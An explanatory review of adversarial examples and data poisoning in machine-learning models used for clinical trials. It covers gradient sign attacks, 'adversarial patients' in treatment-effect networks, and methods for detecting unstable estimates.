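# Adversarial examples in clinical trial data: what they are, what they can distort and how they can be detected

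## What is an adversarial example, and where could one arise in a clinical trial?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that has been changed slightly, in the direction that most harms the model, so that the model errs even though the right answer has not changed. The familiar case is a photograph with faint noise added. People still recognise the object, but the model identifies it as a different one. A clinical trial tests a treatment by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others, and its data are mostly rows of numbers about those patients. Machine learning now helps to recruit patients, read their scans and estimate who benefits. At each of these points, a small change to the data, whether deliberate or accidental, could cause a model to produce a wrong output.

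Research on such inputs began with spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer who is penalized for each altered word, and computed the edit with the smallest penalty that would get a message past the filter. Lowd and Meek soon added attacks by spammers who do not know the filter's weights. For some years, many people expected nonlinear models to resist such attacks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recount how the makers of one nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files got only 0.025% of their attacks past it in 2013, and how an attack that followed the model's own gradient later defeated detectors of that kind. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team wanted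 to see what image networks had learned and expected that changing a label would require a visible change to the picture, but found that changes the eye could hardly detect were enough. This led to a wave of work on deep networks in 2014 and 2015, so many papers date the field to 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

### Two formal definitions

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ the list of numbers that describes one patient, and $y$ the right label, which the model gets right at the start. An adversarial example is then the nearest input that the model misclassifies:

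$$\min_{r}\ \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)\neq y .$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation, or change made to the input, and $\|r\|$ is its size under a chosen distance. Szegedy and colleagues used Euclidean length and required the model to output a particular wrong label. The spam problem of 2004 has the same form but uses the cost of the edits instead of distance.

The other common definition fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

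$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad S=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The loss $L$ grows as the model's prediction moves away from $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's fitted parameters, which are held fixed. The max norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest change to any single entry of $x$, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps that change. The solution counts as an adversarial example only if the model errs on it.

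Which definition to use depends on the purpose. The distance to the nearest misclassified input measures how fragile a prediction is. But Biggio and Roli point out that a real attacker would go beyond the smallest change that works, and would use the largest change allowed to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. They recommend plotting a model's accuracy against the maximum allowed change, to show how quickly accuracy falls as that limit rises.

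Neither formula ensures that $y$ is still correct after the change. Anyone can check this for a photograph by looking at it. In a patient's record, a large enough rise in blood pressure changes the patient's real risk, so the budget has to be small enough that a doctor would still see the same clinical picture.

### The gradient sign methods

For a neural network neither problem has an easy exact solution, so attackers follow the gradient $\nabla_x L$, a list with one slope per input that gives how fast the loss rises as that input rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

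$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, $+1$ or $-1$. Every input therefore moves by the full budget, up if that raises the loss and down otherwise.

One big step can overshoot when the loss surface bends. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small ones instead, and Mądry and colleagues write the general form, projected gradient descent, as

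$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The superscript $t$ counts steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. If an entry differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves it back to the nearest edge of the allowed range.

Kurakin and colleagues note that none of these methods guarantees a misclassification. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This suggests that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, although they acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may exist. A failed attack is therefore some evidence that a model is robust, but not proof.

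### One example by hand

A logistic risk model multiplies each covariate (a characteristic recorded before treatment, such as age or blood pressure) by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get the log-odds $z$ of an event. It then converts the log-odds into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a model has three standardised covariates, so one unit of each is one standard deviation among patients, and their weights are 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5. The model labels anyone with a risk above 50% as high-risk. One patient has log-odds of 0.3, a risk of 57%, and is therefore labelled high-risk. Suppose that label is right, so $y=1$.

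For this model the gradient of the loss is $(p-y)\,w$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Since $p-y = 0.57-1$ is negative, the signs of the gradient are the signs of the weights reversed: down, up, down. With a budget of 0.15:

| Covariate | Weight | Move | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | −0.15 | −0.180 |
| Second | −0.8 | +0.15 | −0.120 |
| Third | 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.075 |
| Total | | | −0.375 |

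The total change in the log-odds is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.15 \times 2.5$. This lowers the log-odds to −0.075 and the risk to 48%, which flips the label. If the first covariate were systolic blood pressure with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, the attack would change it by 3 mmHg.

The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is $0.3/2.5 = 0.12$. In Euclidean distance, the boundary is $0.3/\sqrt{1.2^2+0.8^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.20$ away, and the shortest route changes the first covariate most because it has the largest weight. A second step would add nothing, because the gradient of a logistic model has the same signs everywhere, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the fast method is exact in this case. The attack was easy, though, because this patient started near the boundary. Someone with log-odds of 3, a risk of 95%, would still have a risk of 93% after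 the same attack.

More covariates make confident predictions easier to overturn. With $n$ covariates and an average absolute weight $m$, the worst-case shift in log-odds is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while no single covariate moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Give a model 100 covariates with weights of 0.2 in absolute size and a shift of 0.3 needs a change of only 0.015 standard deviations in each. Random changes of that size mostly cancel: their typical total is 0.03, a tenth of what the flip requires. (The growth depends on the weights not shrinking as covariates come in, and many fitting methods do shrink them.)

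Experiments on handwritten digits show that worst-case changes can cause far more errors than random ones. Goodfellow and colleagues raised a logistic model's error rate in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% by moving each pixel by a quarter of its range. Szegedy and colleagues reduced classifiers' accuracy to 0% with changes of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

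Researchers dispute whether the same arithmetic explains the weakness of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, more than lines in random directions did. So the sum above, which holds exactly for the logistic scores common in medicine, is at best a rough guide for a deep network.

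### What a trial's dataset contains

A trial dataset is a table with one row per patient. Randomisation assigns each patient by chance to one of two or more arms, the groups that receive different treatments. The covariates describe each patient at the start, and the outcome, which the protocol names in advance, describes what happened afterwards. Most large trials run at several sites, usually hospitals or clinics, whose staff enter the data. Some values are always missing, for example because a blood sample got lost or a patient stopped coming.

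Four invented rows show the layout of data from a trial of a new diabetes drug. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

| Patient | Site | Arm | Age | HbA1c at start (%) | Later HbA1c if on new drug | Later HbA1c if on standard drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | New | 54 | 8.4 | 7.1 | never observed |
| 102 | A | Standard | 61 | 8.1 | never observed | 7.9 |
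| 201 | B | New | 47 | missing | 7.6 | never observed |
| 202 | B | Standard | 66 | 9.0 | never observed | missing |

The last two columns hold the potential outcomes, $Y_1$ with the new treatment and $Y_0$ without it. A real dataset has a single outcome column, because each patient experiences only one of the two. Better follow-up could have filled the blank in patient 202's row, but not the cells marked "never observed".

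Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, define the individual treatment effect, or ITE, as

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_1 - Y_0 \mid x\,],$$

the expected difference between the potential outcomes for a patient with covariates $x$. The name promises a little too much, since $\tau(x)$ is an average over everybody who shares those covariates. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of $\tau(x)$ over the whole population. The propensity score, $e(x) = P(T=1 \mid x)$, is the probability that a patient with covariates $x$ receives the treatment, where $T$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest.

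In ordinary medical records, doctors choose the treatment, so $e(x)$ is unknown and may depend on things that nobody wrote down. In a trial with equal arms, it is 0.5 for everyone by design. Random assignment makes the arms comparable on average, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the ATE. To estimate the ITE, an analyst has to model the outcome under each treatment and subtract one prediction from the other, and no patient's record contains a true value to check the result against. Adversarial patients, the counterpart of adversarial examples in such models, are a distinct problem because this true value is missing.

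### Where a model can go wrong

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a narrative review, found uses for AI at every stage of a trial, including matching patients to trials, scoring sites for risk, cleaning data and detecting side effects. Some of these uses already affect which patients are considered for a trial. In three cancer trials described in *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*, prescreening software found 24–50% more potentially eligible patients than standard methods did. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* also describes synthetic control arms, in which a model uses past patients' records to predict how an untreated group would have fared.

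The two kinds of attack that matter here are evasion, which alters an input to a trained model, and data poisoning, which alters, adds or removes records in the data used to fit a model or calculate an estimate.

| Point in the trial | Evasion | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Edit a candidate's record so that the matching model accepts or rejects it | Alter the past records that trained the matching model |
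| Reading of scans | Alter an image before the model measures it | Alter or mislabel the training images |
| Monitoring of sites | Shape a site's entries so that the model raises no flag | Corrupt the data that the model treats as normal |
| Subgroup search | Little scope, since no finished model receives a new input | Alter covariates or outcomes of trial patients |
| Effect estimation | Little scope, for the same reason | Alter, add or remove trial records, or the past records behind a synthetic control arm |
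| Decision support after the trial | Alter a new patient's record | Alter the trial records that trained the model |

The same alteration can be both evasion and poisoning. If someone alters a scan so that a trained model measures a tumour as smaller than it is, that is evasion. The false measurement then enters the dataset as an outcome and distorts the estimated effect of the drug, which is poisoning. Similarly, an altered blood pressure reading that gets a patient past a recruitment model enters the dataset as a covariate.

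The mathematics differs more sharply. In evasion $\theta$ is fixed and the attacker moves one input. In data poisoning the attacker moves the dataset $D$ and everything computed from it moves too:

$$\max_{D'\in\Phi(D)} A\big(\hat\theta(D')\big),$$

where $\Phi(D)$ is the set of datasets the attacker could produce, $\hat\theta(D')$ is the model or estimate that the analyst would compute from the altered one, and $A$ scores how well the result serves the attacker. In a trial $A$ could simply be the estimated ATE. This is usually the harder search, since each candidate change means computing the estimate again.

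Any claim that an attack is possible needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) grades knowledge from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through grey-box to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A trial coordinator who can retype a few fields and watch a screening tool accept or reject a candidate is a black-box attacker. A statistician with the dataset and the analysis code is close to a white-box attacker. Limited knowledge does not rule out an attack, because the attacker can build examples against a substitute model and hope that they transfer to the real one. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples built for one classifier produced error rates between 2% and 87% on others, so transfer can work but often fails.

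### Errors, outliers, fabrication and population shift

Clinical data contain many faults that are not adversarial examples. Measurement error is the most similar, since it can also be small, but its direction isn't chosen to cause a mistake. If chance had picked the direction of each 0.15 change in the worked example, only one of the eight possible combinations would have flipped the label. That combination can still occur by accident. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs intentionally designed to cause mistakes, which suits security research. In medicine, a worst-case search can also test how much harm unintentional error of a given size could do.

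An outlier is a record far from the others, such as a weight of 700 kg where someone left out a decimal point. An adversarial example lies close to an ordinary record, so a check for extreme values can miss it. A fabricated record describes measurements that nobody took. It may not be intended to fool a model, for instance when a site invents visits to save work, but it has the same effect as data poisoning once it enters an analysis.

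A shift in the patient population changes many records at once and has no target. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) cites a system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that generalised poorly from one recording site to others, although nobody had tampered with the images. Retraining on data from the new sites is a sensible remedy for such a failure but a poor one against an attacker, whose changes depend on the classifier itself. Dalvi and colleagues observed, in work on spam, that methods built for drifting data do not allow for this dependence.

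## What is an adversarial patient in a model of treatment effects?

An adversarial patient is an adversarial example for a model that predicts a patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Papangelou, Sechidis and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Toward an Understanding of Adversarial Examples in Clinical Trials*. An attack can target either prediction or the difference between them. Because the trial records only one of the two outcomes for each patient, it is impossible to tell from the data whether attacks on some of these targets worked.

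### A network with one output per arm

Papangelou and colleagues studied neural networks that split into two branches. A patient's covariates first pass through shared layers, which turn them into an intermediate set of numbers. From those numbers one branch computes $\hat f(x,1)$, the predicted probability of a good outcome with treatment, and the other computes $\hat f(x,0)$, the same probability without it. The estimated ITE is the difference:

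$$\hat\tau(x) = \hat f(x,1) - \hat f(x,0).$$

Training alternates between batches of treated patients and batches of controls. A treated patient's outcome adjusts the shared layers and the treatment branch, but not the control branch. The shared layers are therefore trained on everyone in the trial, which helps because each branch is trained on only one arm. On a benchmark with simulated outcomes, Shalit and colleagues found that a network of this kind had a typical error of 0.95 in its estimated effects for new patients, compared with 2.5 for a separate linear regression in each arm.

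Their error measure is the square root of a quantity called PEHE, short for precision in estimation of heterogeneous effect. Despite the name, a higher value is worse:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{PEHE}} = \int \big(\hat\tau(x) - \tau(x)\big)^2\, p(x)\, dx .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of covariates in the population. Nobody can compute PEHE on real data, because $\tau(x)$ is unknown. Shalit and colleagues proved an upper bound on it for squared-error loss. In a randomised trial, that bound depends only on how well each branch predicts outcomes in its own arm and on how noisy the outcomes are. The bound limits the model's average error, but the model can still be badly wrong about a few people. An adversarial search looks for those people.

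### Four targets for an attack

Suppose for the moment that we know both potential outcomes, $y_1$ and $y_0$, each equal to 1 if the outcome is good and 0 if it is bad. The model labels an outcome good when it gives a good outcome a probability above 0.5. An adversarial patient against output $t$ is the nearest set of covariates $x'$ for which the model's label differs from $y_t$. Since $t$ can be 1 or 0, every patient has two adversarial patients.

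To find one quickly, Papangelou and colleagues followed the gradient of the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, $J_t = -y_t\log \hat f(x,t) - (1-y_t)\log(1-\hat f(x,t))$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J_t = \beta_t\,\nabla_x \hat f(x,t), \qquad \beta_t = \begin{cases} -1/\hat f(x,t) & \text{if } y_t = 1,\\ \;\;\,1/(1-\hat f(x,t)) & \text{if } y_t = 0.\end{cases}$$

So the attack lowers the predicted probability when the real outcome is good and raises it when the real outcome is bad.

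For a treated patient, an analyst can compute $\nabla_x \hat f(x,0)$ from the model and the covariates. But the sign of $\beta_0$ in the formula depends on the counterfactual outcome $y_0$, which nobody observed, so the analyst cannot tell which of two opposite directions leads to an error. One of them does raise the loss unless the gradient is zero, which is why Papangelou and colleagues could prove that such directions exist while conceding that they cannot be identified from trial data.

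An attacker can also target both outputs at once by maximising a weighted sum of the two losses, $\pi J_1 + (1-\pi)J_0$, with $\pi$ between 0 and 1. Papangelou and colleagues conjecture that $\pi$ could express how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

The remaining target is the ITE itself. For one patient, the squared error is $(\hat\tau(x) - (y_1-y_0))^2$. Its gradient, leaving out a factor of 2, is

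$$\gamma\,\big(\nabla_x \hat f(x,1) - \nabla_x \hat f(x,0)\big), \qquad \gamma = \hat\tau(x) - (y_1 - y_0).$$

| Target | Direction of the attack | Outcomes needed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment output | $\beta_1\nabla \hat f(x,1)$ | $y_1$ | The prediction under, say, chemotherapy |
| Control output | $\beta_0\nabla \hat f(x,0)$ | $y_0$ | The prediction under standard care |
| Both outputs | $\pi\beta_1\nabla \hat f(x,1) + (1-\pi)\beta_0\nabla \hat f(x,0)$ | Both | Both predictions together |
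| ITE | $\gamma\,(\nabla \hat f(x,1) - \nabla \hat f(x,0))$ | The difference $y_1-y_0$ | The estimated benefit |

When treatment changes the patient's outcome, so that $y_1 \neq y_0$, attacks on both outputs and attacks on the ITE shift the predictions in the same directions, and each undermines both correct predictions. The attacks differ when treatment makes no difference. Suppose a patient would recover either way, and the model predicts a probability of recovery of 0.8 with treatment and 0.7 without it. An attack on both outputs lowers both probabilities, perhaps to 0.6 and 0.5, and the estimated ITE stays at 0.1. An attack on the ITE instead raises the probability with treatment and lowers the one without it, perhaps to 0.9 and 0.6, which triples the estimated benefit although the true benefit is zero. If this patient was in the treatment arm, the attack on the ITE also makes the model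 more confident, correctly, that the patient would recover with treatment. The trial recorded only that outcome, so checking the model against recorded outcomes would show an improvement.

### Same labels, much smaller benefit

Papangelou and colleagues illustrate the ITE attack with a patient for whom treatment works ($y_1 = 1$ and $y_0 = 0$). They then suppose a second patient within a small region around the first, with the same two potential outcomes but slightly different covariates.

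| | Original patient | Nearby patient |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability with treatment | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Predicted probability without treatment | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Predicted labels | good, bad | good, bad |
| Estimated ITE | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Squared error against the true difference of 1 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The neighbour's estimated benefit is half a point lower than the original patient's, and the squared error of the estimate is seven times as large. The ordinary definition would not count the neighbour as an adversarial example, because both labels are still right. But if analysts selected a subgroup of patients whose estimated benefit exceeds 0.5, they would include the original patient and exclude the neighbour.

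The fall changes the treatment decision only if it takes the estimate below the benefit required for treatment. At 0.2 the estimate is still positive, so a doctor who treats everyone with a positive estimate would treat both patients. Li and Brunskill (2026) similarly stress in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* that effects can differ across a population while the same treatment remains best for everyone. An attack on the ITE can change a decision when the drug is expensive or has serious side effects, because the required benefit is then well above zero.

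The example also has a weakness, because the ITE is an average and each patient's outcomes depend partly on chance. If nine in ten patients with these covariates do well with treatment and two in ten do well without it, 0.7 is the correct answer for the original patient, and the "error" of 0.09 is due only to chance. The fall to 0.2 would still be a mistake if the neighbour's true chances are about the same, but nobody can verify that in a real trial.

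### The experiments

Papangelou and colleagues began with invented patients, whose true effects they knew. Each patient had 15 features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the log-odds of a good outcome were

$$-1 + 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2 - 0.5X_7 + 0.5X_2X_7 + 2T\cdot\mathbf{1}(x\in S),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(x\in S)$ is 1 for patients in a subgroup $S$ and 0 for everyone else. Treatment therefore helps only members of $S$, whom two of the features define: one has to lie below 0.545 and the other above −0.545. About half of all patients qualify. The team generated 2,000 patients, used half of them for training and a quarter each for tuning and testing, and averaged the results over 100 simulated sets of outcomes.

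They ran the iterative gradient sign method against three losses: the loss on the observed outcome, the true PEHE, and an approximation of PEHE that fills in the missing outcome from the most similar patient in the other arm. The attack directions had different effects, as the theory predicts. Attacks on the ITE only slightly affected the loss on observed outcomes, and vice versa, because such an attack often fails to push the patient across a decision boundary. Sometimes it even increased the model's confidence in a correct prediction, as with the patient who would recover either way.

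Papangelou and colleagues' second experiment used covariates from real children in the Infant Health and Development Program. *Robust Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) describes the program as a randomised experiment in which premature babies of low birth weight received intensive child care and home visits from a trained provider, and researchers measured the children's IQ at age three. The data covered 985 subjects and 25 features of the child and mother, 6 continuous and 19 binary. Papangelou and colleagues replaced the real IQ scores with a simulated good-or-bad outcome and averaged their results over 1,000 simulated versions. Their network had two shared layers and two layers per branch, each 50 nodes wide.

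To keep the altered children believable, they changed only birth weight, head circumference and the mother's age, and rounded each to a value it can really take. Small changes to these three were enough to make the model predict wrongly. In their illustration, one child received the treatment and had a bad outcome, but the model predicted a good outcome for a child who differed slightly in two features.

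How bad that mistake is depends on the outcome nobody saw:

| With treatment | Without treatment | The treatment is |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | Ineffective |
| Bad | Good | Harmful |
| Good | Bad | Essential |
| Good | Good | Unnecessary |

The real child belongs in one of the first two rows, where the right decision is not to treat. The altered prediction moves the child to one of the last two rows, and a doctor who followed it might treat a child whom the treatment harms.

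### Prognostic and predictive features

The third experiment concerned subgroup identification, the search for patients who benefit unusually strongly from a drug, which is a routine part of analysing late-stage trials. It requires distinguishing prognostic features, which affect the outcome whatever the treatment, from predictive features, which change how much the treatment helps. In the invented diabetes trial from the previous section, age would be prognostic if older patients later had higher blood sugar in both arms, and HbA1c would be predictive if the new drug's advantage were larger for patients whose HbA1c was high at the start. A feature can be both. Trial designers use prognostic features to balance the arms, but subgroups should be defined by predictive ones.

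In the simulation above, the features that define $S$ also affect the outcome without treatment, so they are both predictive and prognostic. Papangelou and colleagues therefore added a second version in which $X_3$ and $X_4$ only define the subgroup, and $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_7$ are purely prognostic. They then altered patients' other features while holding the predictive ones fixed, so that membership of the true subgroup could not change. The model still moved some patients out of the estimated subgroup and others into it. Attacks on the ITE did more damage than attacks on the observed outcome.

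As a remedy, they tried adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. They held the two most predictive features constant, let the attack change the others, and gave altered and unaltered patients equal weight. PEHE fell and the network found the subgroup more accurately. They attribute these improvements to the network learning to give similar predictions for patients who differ only in features irrelevant to the treatment's benefit.

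That explanation is slightly wrong. In their formula, treatment adds a constant 2 to the *log-odds* of a good outcome for every member of the subgroup, but the ITE is a difference between *probabilities*, so it also depends on the prognostic features. For a member whose prognostic features are all average, treatment raises the chance of a good outcome from 27% to 73%, a gain of 46 percentage points. For one who is two standard deviations below average on both $X_1$ and $X_2$, it raises the chance from 5% to 27%, a gain of 22 points. A perfect model would therefore give these two patients different estimates. Small attacks change the true ITE only slightly. Moving $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_7$ by 0.3 standard deviations each, in the direction that worsens the average patient's outlook, changes it by only about 2 points, which cannot justify a large change in the estimate. The effect on the true ITE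 would matter if someone trained a network against much larger changes.

### Edge cases and warning flags

Papangelou and colleagues argue that, in healthcare, attackers are less of a concern than real patients with an unlucky combination of characteristics. They suggest using adversarial patients as warnings, by searching for a small change to each patient's characteristics that would overturn the model's advice and telling the doctor when one exists. They also propose looking for features to which several kinds of model are sensitive, so that clinic staff can record those features with special care.

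This view has considerable merit, because natural variation and imprecise measurement affect every patient, whereas tampering requires a motive and access to the records. If a baby's head circumference has an uncertainty of half a centimetre and a change of a quarter of a centimetre would reverse the model's recommendation, the doctor should know, even if attacks on such models never happen.

A worst-case search shows that a harmful combination of changes exists but doesn't estimate how often one occurs. The chance that random errors match the most harmful combination of signs falls from one in eight with three features to one in 32,768 with 15, although many less extreme combinations may also do harm. Features are correlated too. Heavier babies tend to have larger heads, so an attack that raises birth weight and lowers head size describes a child doctors seldom see. To learn how many patients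 are at risk, researchers would have to draw changes from the distribution of real measurement errors and count how often the model's advice flips.

Purely random error has a milder effect on a trial as a whole. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) derives it for a randomised trial in which a predictive feature $U$ comes with random error $e$, both centred on zero and independent of each other and of the treatment. If the true interaction between treatment and feature is $\theta$, a linear model fitted to the noisy feature finds

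$$\theta^{\text{obs}} = \theta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

A random error with half the standard deviation of the feature shrinks the apparent interaction by a fifth. Random error makes patients look more alike in their response than they are, whereas an adversarial change can exaggerate the difference or reverse it. The formula fails if the error depends on the treatment, for instance because staff measure treated patients more carefully.

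A flag marks a patient for whom the model's estimate is unstable, but the estimate may still be correct. In the first simulation, the true benefit drops abruptly from about 46 points to nothing at the edge of $S$, so a correct model should give very different estimates for two patients on either side of that edge. A model whose estimates are stable but wrong across a whole region will raise no flags there.

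### What rests on the simulations

All of the results above come from simulated outcomes. The team needed simulation to know the true effects, but this meant that a formula determined whether two similar babies had the same outcome. That formula, response surface B, makes the average untreated outcome an exponential function of the covariates and the average treated outcome a linear one. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) points out that it was one of several formulas designed to compare statistical methods rather than to resemble a realistic outcome. *B-SLIM* (2026) still uses a version of the benchmark with 747 children, which is smaller because its maker removed treated children with non-white mothers to unbalance the arms.

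These models have done worse on real trials. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, tested 17 methods on two large trials of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They trained each method on two thirds of the patients and checked it on the rest, and none of the 17 passed. A pair of logistic regressions, one per arm, seemed to work in the training data, where patients it predicted aspirin would harm did fare worse on aspirin and those it predicted would benefit did better. This pattern disappeared in the test data. More complex methods separated the groups more sharply in training but also failed in the test data. Methods trained on one trial and tested on the other failed too.

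Aspirin may help most stroke patients by a similar amount, in which case there was little difference between patients for any method to find. Even so, the result is a problem for the idea of an adversarial patient. The definition assumes that the model's estimate for a patient is correct, and concerns how small a change makes it wrong. If the model's individual estimates are mostly noise, a search around each patient will raise many flags, and these will reflect the training sample more than the patients.

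For a treated patient who did well, the nearest-neighbour approximation uses the outcome of the most similar control as the missing $y_0$, which can reverse the direction of the attack. If such controls have a 20% chance of a good outcome, then one time in five the borrowed outcome is good, the apparent benefit is 0 instead of 1, and the attack pushes an estimate of 0.7 up when it should push it down. The most similar control may also not be very similar. With 15 independent features and about 500 training patients in the other arm, the nearest neighbour of an ordinary patient is roughly three standard deviations away, much further than any small perturbation would move the patient. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) includes this problem in its simulations, where 17 of 20 covariates are noise and looking for similar patients across all 20 does harm, while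 looking across the three relevant ones helps.

The reasoning is also circular. *MALTS* (2018) proves that matching a patient to the nearest neighbour recovers individual effects with high probability if patients who are close together in the same arm usually have close outcomes. This assumes local smoothness, but the attack is meant to find where the model departs from local smoothness. Where the truth is not smooth either, the method will count a correct prediction as an error.

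Adversarial training required a list of features to protect, which Papangelou and colleagues assumed would come from doctors or an algorithm. *Statistical Learning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) describes such features as hard to find because trials have little statistical power to detect them and flexible models overfit. The search becomes harder when the feature is badly measured. In a simulated trial in *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025), a causal forest (a standard method that averages many decision trees) detected differing effects best when the relevant feature was accurate. When the recorded value carried no information, only tests that compare how much outcomes vary within each arm still detected them reliably. If analysts leave a truly predictive feature off the protected list, adversarial training teaches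 the network to ignore it, which makes the network stable but removes information about who benefits.

### Later work on stability

One way around the missing counterfactual is to test only whether the estimate stays stable under small changes to the patient's data, not whether it is correct. Sun, He and colleagues (2023) did this for online marketing in *Robustness-enhanced Uplift Modeling with Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, where "uplift" is the ITE of a discount or other incentive. Their attack searches for the nearby $x'$ at which $\hat\tau(x')$ differs most from the model's original estimate $\hat\tau(x)$. The search doesn't require knowing either potential outcome, so analysts could also run it on a real trial.

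Sun and colleagues then trained their model against these attacks, limiting the attacks to a set of influential features that the model selects. On data from 3.6 million users of a Chinese video platform, the Qini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks people by how much they respond to treatment, was 2.44 with this training and 2.11 without it. Their method also had the best Qini score on the infant dataset, 0.90 against 0.84 for the runner-up. It did less well on a second ranking measure, where a rival method beat it on both datasets when users were sorted into five groups. Their evidence that models are fragile comes from adding slight random noise to 30% of the continuous features and retraining the model, which sometimes reversed the ranking of users by estimated effect. This is closer to accidental data poisoning than to an adversarial patient.

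Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly looked at this second kind of stability, where the training data change and the patient stays the same. *Consistent Labeling Across Group Assignments* (2025) retrains a model 30 times on the same people, randomly reassigning them to arms each time, and counts how many get significantly different estimates depending on their arm. Their covariates never change, so any difference is a fault of the method. Li and Brunskill found something similar in a trial that compared a drug, psychotherapy and both together for chronic depression. Learning a personalised treatment rule on a random half of the patients and testing it on the other half suggested a significant benefit from personalising in 8% of splits. Their own test, which combines many splits, found no benefit, in line with earlier analyses of the trial.

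Other methods give the doctor a range instead of a single estimate. Liu and Ghassami (2026), in *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error*, consider records in which a patient's true severity is unknown and is recorded only through a physician's imperfect grading. When severity also influenced who got the treatment, the data may narrow the effect only to an interval. If that interval contains zero, the data do not show whether treatment helps or harms. Such an interval could give a clearer warning than an adversarial search, because it shows the doctor which decision is in doubt and why. This approach applies mainly to ordinary medical records, because randomisation removes the link between severity and treatment. Prediction intervals for individual effects serve a similar purpose in other settings, although *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026)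 cautions that their guarantees hold on average over patients and do not determine the effect for any one patient.

### The list of open questions

Papangelou and colleagues ended their paper with a list of open problems. Researchers have since worked on several of them, often without reference to treatment effects.

Medically plausible attacks, which they called for, have been developed furthest outside this field. *SurvAttack* (2024) swaps diagnosis codes for clinically similar ones to mislead models that predict survival, and *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) bases the size of its perturbations on measurement error and natural variation. Either approach could in principle replace the rule of changing three features and rounding. Other work, including *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026), examines whether someone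 could attack the ATE.

On guarantees there is less to report. A proof that no small change can move the estimate much would need a limit on how steeply the network responds to its inputs, known as a Lipschitz constant. If the two outputs have constants $L_1$ and $L_0$, then

$$|\hat\tau(x') - \hat\tau(x)| \le (L_1+L_0)\,\|x'-x\| .$$

Theoretical papers tend to assume such a limit. *Enhancing Treatment Effect Estimation via Active Learning* (2025), for example, does so on the grounds that a well-regularised network should be smooth. *Improving RCT-Based Treatment Effect Estimation Under Covariate Mismatch via Calibrated Alignment* (2026) tried to compute one. It obtained upper bounds for the final prediction layers, but the bounds for the earlier layers, which every covariate passes through, were too loose to be useful, so it treats its numbers as diagnostics rather than certified limits.

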